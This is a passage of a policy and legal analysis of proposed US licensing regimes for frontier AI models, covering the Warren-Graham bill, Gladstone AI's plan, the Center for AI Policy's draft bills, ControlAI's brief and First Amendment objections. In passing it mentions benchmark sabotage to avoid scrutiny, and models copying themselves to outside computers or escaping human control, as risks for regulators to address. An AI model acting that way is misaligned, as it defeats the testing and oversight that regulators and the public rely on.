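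### The revocation clause in the Warren-Graham bill

Another Senate proposal that summer did have a revocation clause. On July 27, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, which would create a commission to regulate digital platforms. An office within the commission would license the operators of "dominant platforms", and those operators could not do business as corporations without a license.

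These licenses depend on size. A platform owned by a publicly traded company could need one if it had 50 million monthly users in the United States and its owner had a market value above $550 billion. *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (Lenhart, 2023) says the definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, because it covers services that answer users' queries with large amounts of information. Lenhart also noted that licensing by risk can shut out new competitors, which limiting licenses to the largest companies avoids. However, a small company could then train a dangerous model without a license.

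The office "shall grant" a license to every operator that the commission designates as dominant, without a safety review, so the scheme relies almost entirely on revocation. The commission would have to consider whether the operator "has engaged in repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to address the causes, for instance by firing the responsible executives. The operator would have 180 days to respond to a petition, and the commission would have up to another 180 days to rule. Revocation would take effect at least a year after that. An operator that used all the time allowed could stay in business for about two years without even going to court.

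This clause would be almost useless in the test case, because the developer has broken no law, let alone repeatedly, and nobody has suffered harm. A court injunction would be a better route. As Lenhart described it, the bill's duty of care would forbid companies of any size that handle personal data from designing services in a way likely to cause physical injury. The commission's power to ask a court for a preliminary injunction against a violation would not depend on the license, but the commission would have to show that the duty covers injuries a user inflicts on other people.

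### What became of the two proposals

The Warren-Graham bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction. LegiScan's entry for the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* shows no later action, and the bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but none appeared, and there is no sign that he and Hawley ever introduced the framework's licensing regime as a bill. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still classed the framework as a proposal in 2026. The two senators' 2025 bill on advanced AI would instead create a federal evaluation program.

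## The think-tank draft bills of 2024 and 2025

With no bill from Blumenthal and Hawley, outside groups wrote their own proposals. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, an AI safety company, published a plan that included a new federal agency to regulate advanced AI. On April 9 the Center for AI Policy released a complete draft bill, with four kinds of permit and a power to suspend them in an emergency. The center rewrote the bill a year later, and ControlAI, another advocacy group, proposed its own licensing system.

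### Gladstone AI's action plan

The State Department commissioned Gladstone's plan. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, work on it began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and involved conversations with more than 200 people, including executives at leading AI companies and national security officials.

Claims Journal (2024) described a four-stage plan. The government would start with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, and use the time gained to set up basic oversight and build its own expertise. It would then create a lasting legal regime with a new regulatory agency, and finally try to extend that regime to other countries. This order partly answers Blumenthal's worry that an agency might know too little to do its job, since the government would have been hiring and learning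 for some time before the agency opened.

Gladstone's method for choosing thresholds also used the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current state of the art. The plan's executive summary, *AI Action Plan* (2024), describes an example regime that aims for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

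A rough calculation shows how such a target becomes a threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds. An actor that needs 18 months to match GPT-4 can therefore have computing power of at most

2 × 10^25 ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4 × 10^17 operations per second.

A regulator could let anyone run computers below that speed and require a license above it. It would set a lower limit if it assumed the worst case, because an actor with better algorithms needs fewer operations.

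The method has an advantage over the usual 10^26 threshold because it ties the number to how much warning a government would have before an unlicensed actor caught up. But in a reply to *On the Gladstone Report*, a review of the plan, a Gladstone representative wrote that all the plan's numerical thresholds were examples and that the field was changing too quickly to fix them. Gladstone wanted the regulator to have broad freedom to set its own.

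The Center for AI Policy supplied bill language for this part of the plan in its draft *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). On the draft's web page, the group said the bill corresponded to Line of Effort 4, where Gladstone set out its example regime. The group praised Gladstone's 284-page report but did not endorse every suggestion in it.

### Tiers in the 2024 draft

The center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*. The president would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years, or lobby for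 three years after leaving. The administration could hire faster than other agencies and pay many of its staff 150 percent of the usual base rate.

The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Systems it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, and no ground for a higher tier | Register the training plan; test every month |
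| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | Defined by the administration within 12 months of enactment | Meet further deployment rules, due within 30 months |

The lowest threshold is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual 10^26. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which puts it well inside the medium tier. Mowshowitz, who liked much of the bill, thought the threshold was too low.

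A medium-concern developer does not need a permit, but it must register who is training the system, where, for what purpose, and the maximum computing power to be used. It must then test the system each month on benchmarks the administration selects. If the system scores 80 percent on any of the benchmarks that mark a high-concern system, the developer must report the result and stop training.

That automatic stop is one of the best ideas in the draft. Developers that use enough compute have to test their models, but they have to stop only if the test results require it, and no official needs to decide first. The stop works only for capabilities that the benchmarks measure, and only if the developer tests honestly. The draft would make it a misdemeanor to sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny, a penalty Mowshowitz considered too light.

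### Four separate permits

High-concern systems need up to four permits, one for each stage of the work:

- A hardware permit covers a specific collection of computers. Its holder must apply again before substantially changing or adding to them.
- A training permit covers one system with the features listed in the application, and new features need a new permit.
- A permit for model weights allows its holder to possess one particular set of weights.
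- A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specified set of users. A substantial change to either requires a new application.

Altman and the two senators had left it unclear whether a license would cover the company or the model. The center's draft would license the model, so the government could act against one system without closing the company. The limit on users would also allow something close to the staged releases that Gary Marcus had suggested in May 2023. A developer could get permission to serve a few thousand researchers, then apply again before offering the model to the public.

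The drawback is that developers would have to file many applications. Mowshowitz worried about how quickly the administration would approve trivial changes, and found it unclear what would count as a new feature. If officials read "substantially" strictly, a company that updates its model every few weeks might spend much of the year waiting for decisions.

Developers of specialized systems, such as those for self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search and image generation, could instead use a fast track that requires a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected that a system's capabilities matter more than its use, since a developer can train a powerful model for a narrow purpose. Jules Robins, who also read the bill and supported it, argued similarly that models trained to predict supply and demand might need a broad understanding of the world to do it well.

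The fast track became part of a public dispute. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the bill would govern everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, replied in a letter to the editor that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. Going by Mowshowitz's account, both overstated. Weather forecasting is on the fast-track list, so a weather model would still need a short application, though one below 10^24 operations would face no restrictions.

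The draft also contains a grandfather clause that exempts existing systems. Altman had likewise wanted to limit licensing to future models. If an exempt model later turned out to be dangerous, the administration would have no permit to suspend and would have to use a power that does not depend on a permit.

### Scores, panels and appeals

The administration would score each application. The draft lists the factors the scores should reflect but leaves the passing score to later rules, which the administration would update at least yearly.

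For a training permit, the considerations include the system's maximum intended capabilities, the developer's theory for predicting how those capabilities will grow, and its plan if the predictions turn out wrong. That plan could include halting training completely and reporting to the government. For a deployment permit, the considerations include the direct danger of bioweapons or hacking, and evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The applicant also has to explain how it would monitor the system and shut it down if necessary.

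Some of the scored factors concern the applicant rather than the system, including the company's demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

Three officials, whom the draft calls AI Judges, would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. The administration would pick the judges at random, and they would have 60 days to decide. They could approve or reject the application, ask for revisions, or attach conditions. The administration could require audits, limits on computing power, insurance, or penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. An applicant could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case from the beginning, and then to the courts.

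### Conditions, halts and the question of revocation

Anyone who knowingly violated a permit's conditions, trained a system after the administration rejected the application, or knowingly lied on an application would commit a felony. Mowshowitz put the prison terms at 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier system without a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail. He disliked that difference, which would make it safer never to apply than to apply and ignore a refusal.

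A criminal penalty does not itself close the service, but the draft gives the administration some power to stop work that it has already permitted. Chilson wrote that if a permitted model "proves too competent, the agency can halt the research", which fits with the scored plans for unexpected capabilities. He meant it as a complaint, but a permit to train one kind of system was hardly meant for a developer that ends up with a much more powerful one.

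A halt to research may not reach a finished model that the public already uses. Mowshowitz's walkthrough mentions no clause for revoking a deployment permit in ordinary times. That is weak evidence that none exists, because he skipped provisions he took to be boilerplate, and a revocation clause could well look like one. If the bill lacked such a clause, *Seatrain*'s requirement of express authority would be an obstacle to an ordinary revocation, and the administration would have to argue that its powers to attach and enforce conditions were enough.

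Well-written permit conditions could fill much of the gap. A deployment permit might require the developer to shut down the service, without waiting for an order, as soon as credible tests showed that the model gave usable help with a biological weapon. The developer would commit a felony if it knowingly kept the service running after that. But the panel would have to foresee the danger, at least in general terms, when it approved the model.

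### Who could declare an emergency

The draft's emergency section contains its express power to suspend permits. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year on the ground that AI posed a risk to national security, and Congress would have to approve a longer one. During the emergency, the president could suspend permits, stop activity involving frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. A final catch-all covers any other action, consistent with the bill, that the administrator considers necessary against "an imminent major security risk". Ignoring an emergency order would be a felony.

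According to Chilson, once the president declared an emergency, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from facilities, and direct federal law enforcement officers.

Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed about how long the administrator could act alone. Chilson wrote that the administrator could "on his own authority, shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months". Green-Lowe accused him of inflating the period and said that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval". Green-Lowe was responsible for writing and editing the bill, so he knew its text well but was also defending his own work.

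Both figures could be accurate. If the administrator's order can last six months but expires after two unless the president approves it, Chilson gave the maximum and left out the condition. He would then be wrong to say that the administrator could impose the full six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe did not deny that an unelected official could act alone. They disagree over whether a shutdown without the president's support could last two months or six.

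Two months is still a long time to halt an entire industry, but it is more reasonable for one dangerous model, because testers need time to confirm a finding and developers need time to attempt a fix. The draft would have been easier to defend if it had set a modest procedure for suspending a single permit and a much harder one for a moratorium. Instead, according to Mowshowitz's summary, the president's declaration makes every power on the list available.

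Mowshowitz was uneasy about emergency powers, but he argued that a president who believed an AI system posed an imminent threat would not wait for Congress to pass a law. He thought it was better to write the power into law than to have the government act anyway "and call it something else". His argument gained some support in 2026, when the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model although no licensing law was in place.

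### The test case under the 2024 draft

The developer in the test case trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, 200 times the draft's lowest threshold. If the model was at or near the frontier, it was a high-concern system from the start, and the developer needed a deployment permit.

The government could suspend that permit once testers found the biological danger. A presidential declaration would clearly allow this. The administrator could probably also act first, since Green-Lowe and Chilson agreed that the draft allows some period of action without the president. A clean record would not protect the developer, because the emergency power depends on a risk, not a violation. *Seatrain* would not help it much either, because the draft lists suspending permits among the emergency powers.

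It is less clear what would happen when the emergency ended. A suspension based on it would lose its legal basis within a year unless Congress extended the emergency. The developer would still have its permit, and if the bill had no ordinary revocation clause, it could argue for turning the same model back on. The administration could use that year to write stricter rules, but it might then have to fight over whether they applied to existing permits.

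The requirement to reapply after a substantial change also creates an incentive against making safety fixes. A developer that retrained its model to remove the dangerous knowledge might need a new deployment permit, while one that left the model alone would keep its existing permit. The administration could avoid this by approving safety fixes quickly, and Mowshowitz's account of the fast track suggests no obstacle to that, but a good bill would explicitly provide for it.

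If the model was not near the frontier, it might have been a medium-concern system at release because early tests missed its dangerous capability. Discovering that capability later would move the model into the high-concern tier, and the developer would be running it without a permit. Altman's capability threshold had the same effect, with no stated consequence. The center's draft at least makes it a crime to use a frontier system without a permit, although applying that to a developer on the day of an unexpected discovery would be harsh.

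The draft goes further than the earlier proposals when the developer has published the weights. Because possession requires a permit, people who downloaded a high-concern model would need one too, and a suspension could make it unlawful for them to keep their copies. The president could also order seizures. In practice, the government could seize copies from a cloud company or a university, but it would have little hope of finding thousands of anonymous copies on home computers.

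The center's draft told the administration to weigh the risk that an open system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" against the benefits of open collaboration, and forbade automatic refusals. Mowshowitz thought this instruction made no sense alongside the scoring factors. A developer that publishes weights cannot trace users, monitor the model or shut it down, and other people can train away its safeguards. An open high-concern model would therefore fail most of the test, despite the ban on automatic refusals.

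Green-Lowe's letter did not really answer this. He denied that the bill would force open projects to track their users, and pointed to the projects' exemption from fees and the instruction to treat them fairly. But neither provision would make up for low scores on traceability and control. An honest defense would have been that some models are too dangerous to publish, an argument Yoshua Bengio had made to the senators the previous summer.

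### Scoring and favoritism

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. The more practical objection was to the discretion scoring gives officials. A company that met every written requirement could still be refused a permit because the panel doubted its reputation or willingness. Mowshowitz, who generally supported the bill, thought the government could use this discretion to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep out newcomers in general. Chilson complained that the agency could attach conditions arbitrarily.

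New companies have particular reason to worry. A firm that has never trained a frontier model cannot easily show that it can forecast what one will do. It also has less money, and "resources" is a factor. A developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a system without knowing what score the system needs for release, and large companies can survive that uncertainty better than small ones.

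In defense of discretion, Mowshowitz argued that developers could too easily game any technical checklist if they could insist on its letter. Rules strict enough to stop a company determined to evade them would have to be much stricter for everyone else. Fixed rules would also go out of date quickly. If officials may ask whether a developer understands its own system and intends to follow its safety plan, they can let a careful company proceed on less strict terms.

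That is a good reason to let officials judge a safety plan, including whether the company can carry it out, but not to score the company's reputation. A company's reputation doesn't affect whether its model helps with a biological weapon, and an official with a grudge can find fault with almost anyone's reputation. A bill can instead name the acts that count against a company, such as breaking earlier conditions or lying to the agency.

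The draft includes some protection against favoritism. Choosing panels at random would make it hard to steer an application toward friendly or hostile judges, the conflict-of-interest rules are strict, and a rejected applicant gets two levels of appeal. But random selection cannot make decisions consistent, because one panel of three officials may value the same plan differently from the next. Consistent decisions need a clear passing mark, which the draft leaves to the administration to set.

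Mowshowitz objected to the appeals for a different reason. A developer could try the panel, the board and the courts, and needed to win only once. Criminal defendants get many chances because the worst mistake is to punish an innocent person, but in AI licensing, he argued, the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous system. He describes the incentives fairly but overlooks that one refusal could bankrupt a small company. The government could also correct a mistaken approval later if it can suspend the permit.

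Critics had a stronger complaint about how the draft treated changes to the rules. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a copy of Mowshowitz's review on the forum LessWrong, called one section a "one-way ratchet". The administration could freely make permits harder to get but needed special findings to make them easier to get. Unless the administrator had exceeded the law, a court could weaken a stricter definition or scoring rule only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risks. If Congress disapproved a rule, the administration could treat a new version as substantially different after changing one material threshold by 20 percent.

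Mowshowitz defended some of these provisions but wanted to delete the last one. The best argument for discretion is that an agency can correct its mistakes as it learns. The ratchet also undermines that argument, because some of those mistakes will be unnecessary rules.

### What the 2025 draft changed

The first version had no congressional sponsors when Chilson wrote about it. The center released a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29, 2025. Green-Lowe said in a fundraising appeal that the group had made it more "Republican-friendly" by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. *Model Legislation* (2025) still described the new version as ambitious by the standards of Congress, and as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity.

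The bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and those that make narrow AI with limited applications, according to the Center for AI Policy's announcement (2025). Before a covered developer could get a deployment permit, independent auditors would have to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. Green-Lowe wrote that the office could block a new system if the audit did not satisfy it.

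Audits also give outside evaluators more bargaining power than they have under voluntary testing, when a company does not have to hire them. Companies often rush these evaluators or let them see only a preview version of a model. Under the draft, a company that obstructed its auditor would risk being unable to release the model. The government would not have to test every model itself, but it would need enough technical staff to tell a good audit from a bad one, so the draft kept special powers to recruit them.

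An auditor's written findings partly answer the charge of favoritism, because they give an applicant something specific to dispute and make it harder for an official to refuse a permit out of dislike. The office would still make the final decision, though, and Green-Lowe's phrase "not satisfied" leaves it a lot of discretion. Private auditors also have a conflict of interest if developers can choose and pay them, since a strict auditor may lose customers.

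The announcement also promised emergency procedures with compensation for "innocent parties", which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. The developer in the test case might be an innocent party. Compensation makes a suspension fairer when nobody has broken a rule, and may make a court more sympathetic to the suspension. It could also make officials hesitate to suspend a developer if the payment came from their own budget.

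But the 2025 bill might not cover the test case at all. Suppose that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training the model would then take 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 139 million chip-hours, and cost

139 million × $2 ≈ $280 million.

That is well under $1 billion, even though the model is over the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Unless the developer's other training costs made up the difference, it would need no deployment permit, so the government would have no permit to suspend. The emergency powers would help only if they applied to developers outside the bill's general scope. A cost threshold also covers fewer models as chips and algorithms improve, because the same capability becomes cheaper to produce.

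A developer above the threshold would need a permit and an audit before releasing a model. If the auditor missed the biological danger, the office would be too late to block the system, and the response would again depend on the emergency powers. Lawsuits would also create an incentive to act. The draft would let private groups sue only after at least $1 billion in tangible damage, but the federal government could sue when a model created a major security risk, possibly before anyone was hurt.

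The center wanted the government to be able to order a pause in AI development, though Green-Lowe made clear that it was not asking for one. The draft's reporting rules for large sales of AI chips would help officials find the computers they would have to switch off. In his appeal, Green-Lowe also warned that the center would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days.

### ControlAI's three licenses

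ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a short policy brief and not a draft bill. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into an independent regulator under a bipartisan commission, funded by fees from the companies it regulated. The regulator would issue three kinds of license:

- A training license for any model above 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose an unacceptable risk.
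- A compute license for cloud companies and data centers above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application license for developers that build on a licensed model, who would declare its purpose and the sector in which they would use it.

The compute threshold is low enough that a data center just below it would be poorly suited to secretly training a frontier model. At 10^17 operations per second, a training run of 10^25 operations would take more than three years. The threshold follows the same reasoning as Gladstone's breakout timeline, but with a smaller number.

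The application license would address IBM's argument that the government should regulate uses. If the government regulated only uses, a company might build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for one harmless use. ControlAI would require a license for training as well as use. It would automatically approve new applications that closely resembled licensed ones and did not significantly increase capability, sparing developers many of the repeat reviews in the center's 2024 draft.

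The brief also lists prohibitions that would apply even to models below the thresholds. They would bar AI from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping its designated environment or improving other AI systems. Another rule, on safety cases, contains a mistake that would make a statute hard to enforce. ControlAI evidently meant to ban systems that lack a safety case, but because of a stray negative, the sentence literally allows only systems for which "a robust safety case cannot be made".

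ControlAI gives no terms for suspending or revoking any of the three licenses. Instead, an expert AI Security Board could "order the shutdown of dangerous AI models or applications", whether or not the model had a license. Because this power depends on danger, the board could close the service in the test case even though the developer had followed every rule.

A shutdown order of this kind would need many more legal provisions. The brief doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger one, how long the order would last, how the developer could challenge it, or whether the training license would survive it. If the license did survive, the developer could go on training a successor with the same dangerous knowledge while its public service stayed closed. If the developer had published the weights, the compute licenses would give the board power over cloud companies that host the model,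 much like the data center license in Microsoft's blueprint.

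## Whether requiring a license to train or release a model is constitutional

Will Duffield of Cato, a libertarian think tank, called the permits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft an unconstitutional prior restraint. The same objection could be made against every licensing proposal. Mowshowitz dismissed it as what one expects from Cato, but that is not a legal argument. If Duffield is right, a court could strike down a licensing law however well Congress drafted its suspension clause.

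A prior restraint is a government rule or order that forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. English law once restrained speech this way, and one of the First Amendment's original purposes was to prevent such restraints, according to Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A licensing scheme for speech can be a prior restraint even if the agency approves nearly every application, because applicants may censor themselves to stay on good terms with officials, and outsiders cannot easily tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one.

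Duffield gave no reasoning for the remark, but the argument behind it is familiar. Software can be a form of expression, so publishing a model's weights may be speech, and a permit requirement blocks that speech until an official allows it. The delay is undisputed, and two federal appeals courts have accepted that software can be expression. Most of the disagreement is over whether weights resemble the software in those cases.

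### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export strong encryption software, and it counted posting a program on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text a programmer writes to create a program. The State Department told him he needed a license.

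In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had argued that it was regulating what the code does, not what it communicates. The panel replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government censor speech for its "functional" aspects. That reply has more force now that people operate computers by talking to language models.

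The panel also explained that some permits, such as a building permit for a newspaper's printing plant, raise no such problem because they give officials few chances to censor anyone. The encryption rules, by contrast, applied directly to expression and put scientists "under the censor's eye on a regular basis".

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, when it voted on September 30, 1999 to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. No second ruling followed. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. But SAN reports in *The US has classified code as weapons before* that the case faded after regulators loosened the rules and ended years later on a technicality. Either way, the panel's opinion is not binding,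 although other courts still cite its reasoning.

The other appeals court decision is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but that the code's function still matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly, and national security could outweigh the interest in speech. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the license requirement was valid, because the rules had changed while the case was pending.

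### Whether weights express anything

Neither decision protected software merely because it was software. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the courts protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Weights are billions of numbers that determine what a machine does, and even a skilled engineer cannot read them. He compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code.

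He also borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. A padlock isn't speech, even if the best way to explain a new one is to hand it to someone. If an object counted as expression whenever it conveyed information about itself, the First Amendment would cover every object.

Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion about weights in *Governing AI R&D*, but they think training algorithms probably are protected, since engineers write, read and discuss them. If so, requiring a license to publish weights would more likely be constitutional than banning the publication of a paper on how to train a model.

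Courts have often let the government restrict software for what it does, even when they treated it as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Mark and Scher also cite a court that upheld an indictment for illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that safety laws such as California's SB 1047 should survive a First Amendment challenge on the same principle.

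Civil liberties groups and supporters of open models have raised constitutional objections to restrictions on open models. A joint comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *NTIA Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

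Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about frontier models that companies release as products. His point about readability is less convincing when applied to a scientist who publishes a small model so that colleagues can check a result, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do. A court could protect that scientist without protecting every release, and a licensing law with a high compute threshold would not cover most such cases.

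He also concedes that users may have rights of their own, since the government could not ban the sale of a video game even though nobody reads its object code. But he argues that most people use models through a hosted service and don't need the weights. That argument answers a challenge to a law that restricts only open release. It fails if the law also requires a license for the hosted service, because denying the license would leave users no way to use the model.

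### Recent rulings on models and their outputs

Users' rights depend largely on whether the text a model produces is speech. Salib (2024), the main scholarly case against protection, argues that it is not, because a developer doesn't choose the words of each answer and the model has no constitutional rights. The paper also argues that treating the text as speech would endanger safety laws.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect much of this text anyway. A person who uses a model to write an essay is speaking through it, even if the result is not quite what the person intended. Readers also have rights, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Neither point requires a court to treat the model itself as a speaker, which Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to do.

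The few rulings so far do not settle the matter. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The ruling came early in the case, and the judge left room to revisit the question. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the judge's statement contrary to law and logic.

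In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that a state law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data probably does not violate the First Amendment. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models. He rejected developer xAI's claim that California was trying to influence the output of the company's models. The decision would help an agency defend a license's reporting conditions, but it would not help the agency defend a refusal to allow a model's release.

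Anthropic won a different kind of case in late August 2026, according to *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026). The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its model and spoke publicly about AI policy. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that the court found violations of the company's rights to free speech and due process. The ruling concerned the company's own speech, so it doesn't show that models or their outputs are protected. It does suggest that an agency could not suspend a license to punish a developer for criticizing the government, which was one of the fears about the 2024 draft. The government could still appeal, and the D.C. Circuit had already denied Anthropic emergency relief in a related case, citing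 deference to military decisions.

No court has ruled on a statute that requires a license for an AI model, because Congress has not passed one. As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech (Mark and Scher, 2025). In late October 2026, Vagle still considered the First Amendment status of model weights unclear (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

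### Training, hosting and publishing weights

A license to train is the easiest kind to defend. Training communicates nothing to anyone, and a permit to run a very large computation resembles the newspaper's building permit. A developer could answer that a building code covers every kind of building, while this law would single out machines that produce language. That argument is not frivolous, because the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newsprint and ink in 1983. A threshold based on computing power would help the government's case, since it applies equally to a model that writes essays and one that designs proteins. A training license that restricted the model's output about politics would be much harder to defend.

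A license for a hosted service affects what users can read and write, so the First Amendment argument is stronger. The level of scrutiny then depends largely on the license's conditions. A test of whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers concerns behavior. If a court agreed that this test was content-neutral, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to be substantially related to an important government interest. A test of whether the model gives instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny and require the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

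Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons could pass even that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. A court may find it harder to apply that reasoning to more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping human control.

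Of the activities a license could cover, publishing weights is the most like ordinary publication, so requiring a permit for it looks the most like a prior restraint. The government also has the greatest need to act beforehand in this case, because it cannot recall published copies. If courts agree with Rozenshtein that weights are not expression, the prior restraint objection mostly fails. Otherwise, to ban publication of a model outright, the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

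A federal judge found that standard met in 1979 and barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case ended without an appeals court ruling after a newspaper published similar information. The order is a helpful precedent for a government that wants to stop the release of a dangerous model, though only a trial court issued it. The case also shows that such an order can become pointless once someone else publishes similar information.

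### What *Freedman v. Maryland* would require

If a court treats an AI license as a restraint on speech, Congress may still be able to make it constitutional with the right procedure. Maryland once required theaters to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who showed a film without submitting it, because the state's procedure did too little to protect him. The *Bernstein* panel summarized the requirements: the restraint may last only for a short, specified period, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed.

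The encryption rules fell well short. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Internal appeals could take any "reasonable" time, and no court could review the final decision. An AI licensing law would need a time limit on the whole process, including appeals within the agency. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft gave its panels 60 days, which would be a start. Congress would also have to say what happens if the agency misses the deadline, and the safest rule would let the developer release the model unless the agency has gone to court.

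Judicial review is simpler to provide, but a developer would have to seek it promptly. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized a September ruling against Elon Musk's side, which held that a First Amendment injury was no longer "irreparable" after a delay of almost three months before suing.

The burden of proof is the hardest requirement to reconcile with AI licensing. Under most proposals, the developer must show that its model is safe, whereas under *Freedman* the government would have to show that the model is dangerous. Since nobody can yet measure many of these risks well, whichever side has the burden will often lose. If *Freedman* applied in full, the government's licensing power would become much closer to a power to seek a court order.

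A licensing law may not have to include all of *Freedman*'s procedures. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices kept the requirements of a deadline and quick judicial review but would not have required the city to go to court, because the city was not judging the content of anyone's speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit rule for events in a Chicago park did not need any of these procedures, though it still had to give officials adequate standards. This lighter treatment might cover a licensing test for dangerous behavior but not one for dangerous text.

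Even the lighter version would be a problem for the 2024 draft's reputation score, because Mark and Scher list clear standards for approval among the safeguards that a licensing scheme needs. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for weights, even though the courts may never require them. This is sensible for deadlines, clear criteria and judicial review, which the government could easily provide. Including the burden of proof is a more serious choice, because it could determine whether a doubtful model is released.

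### Suspending a license that a developer already holds

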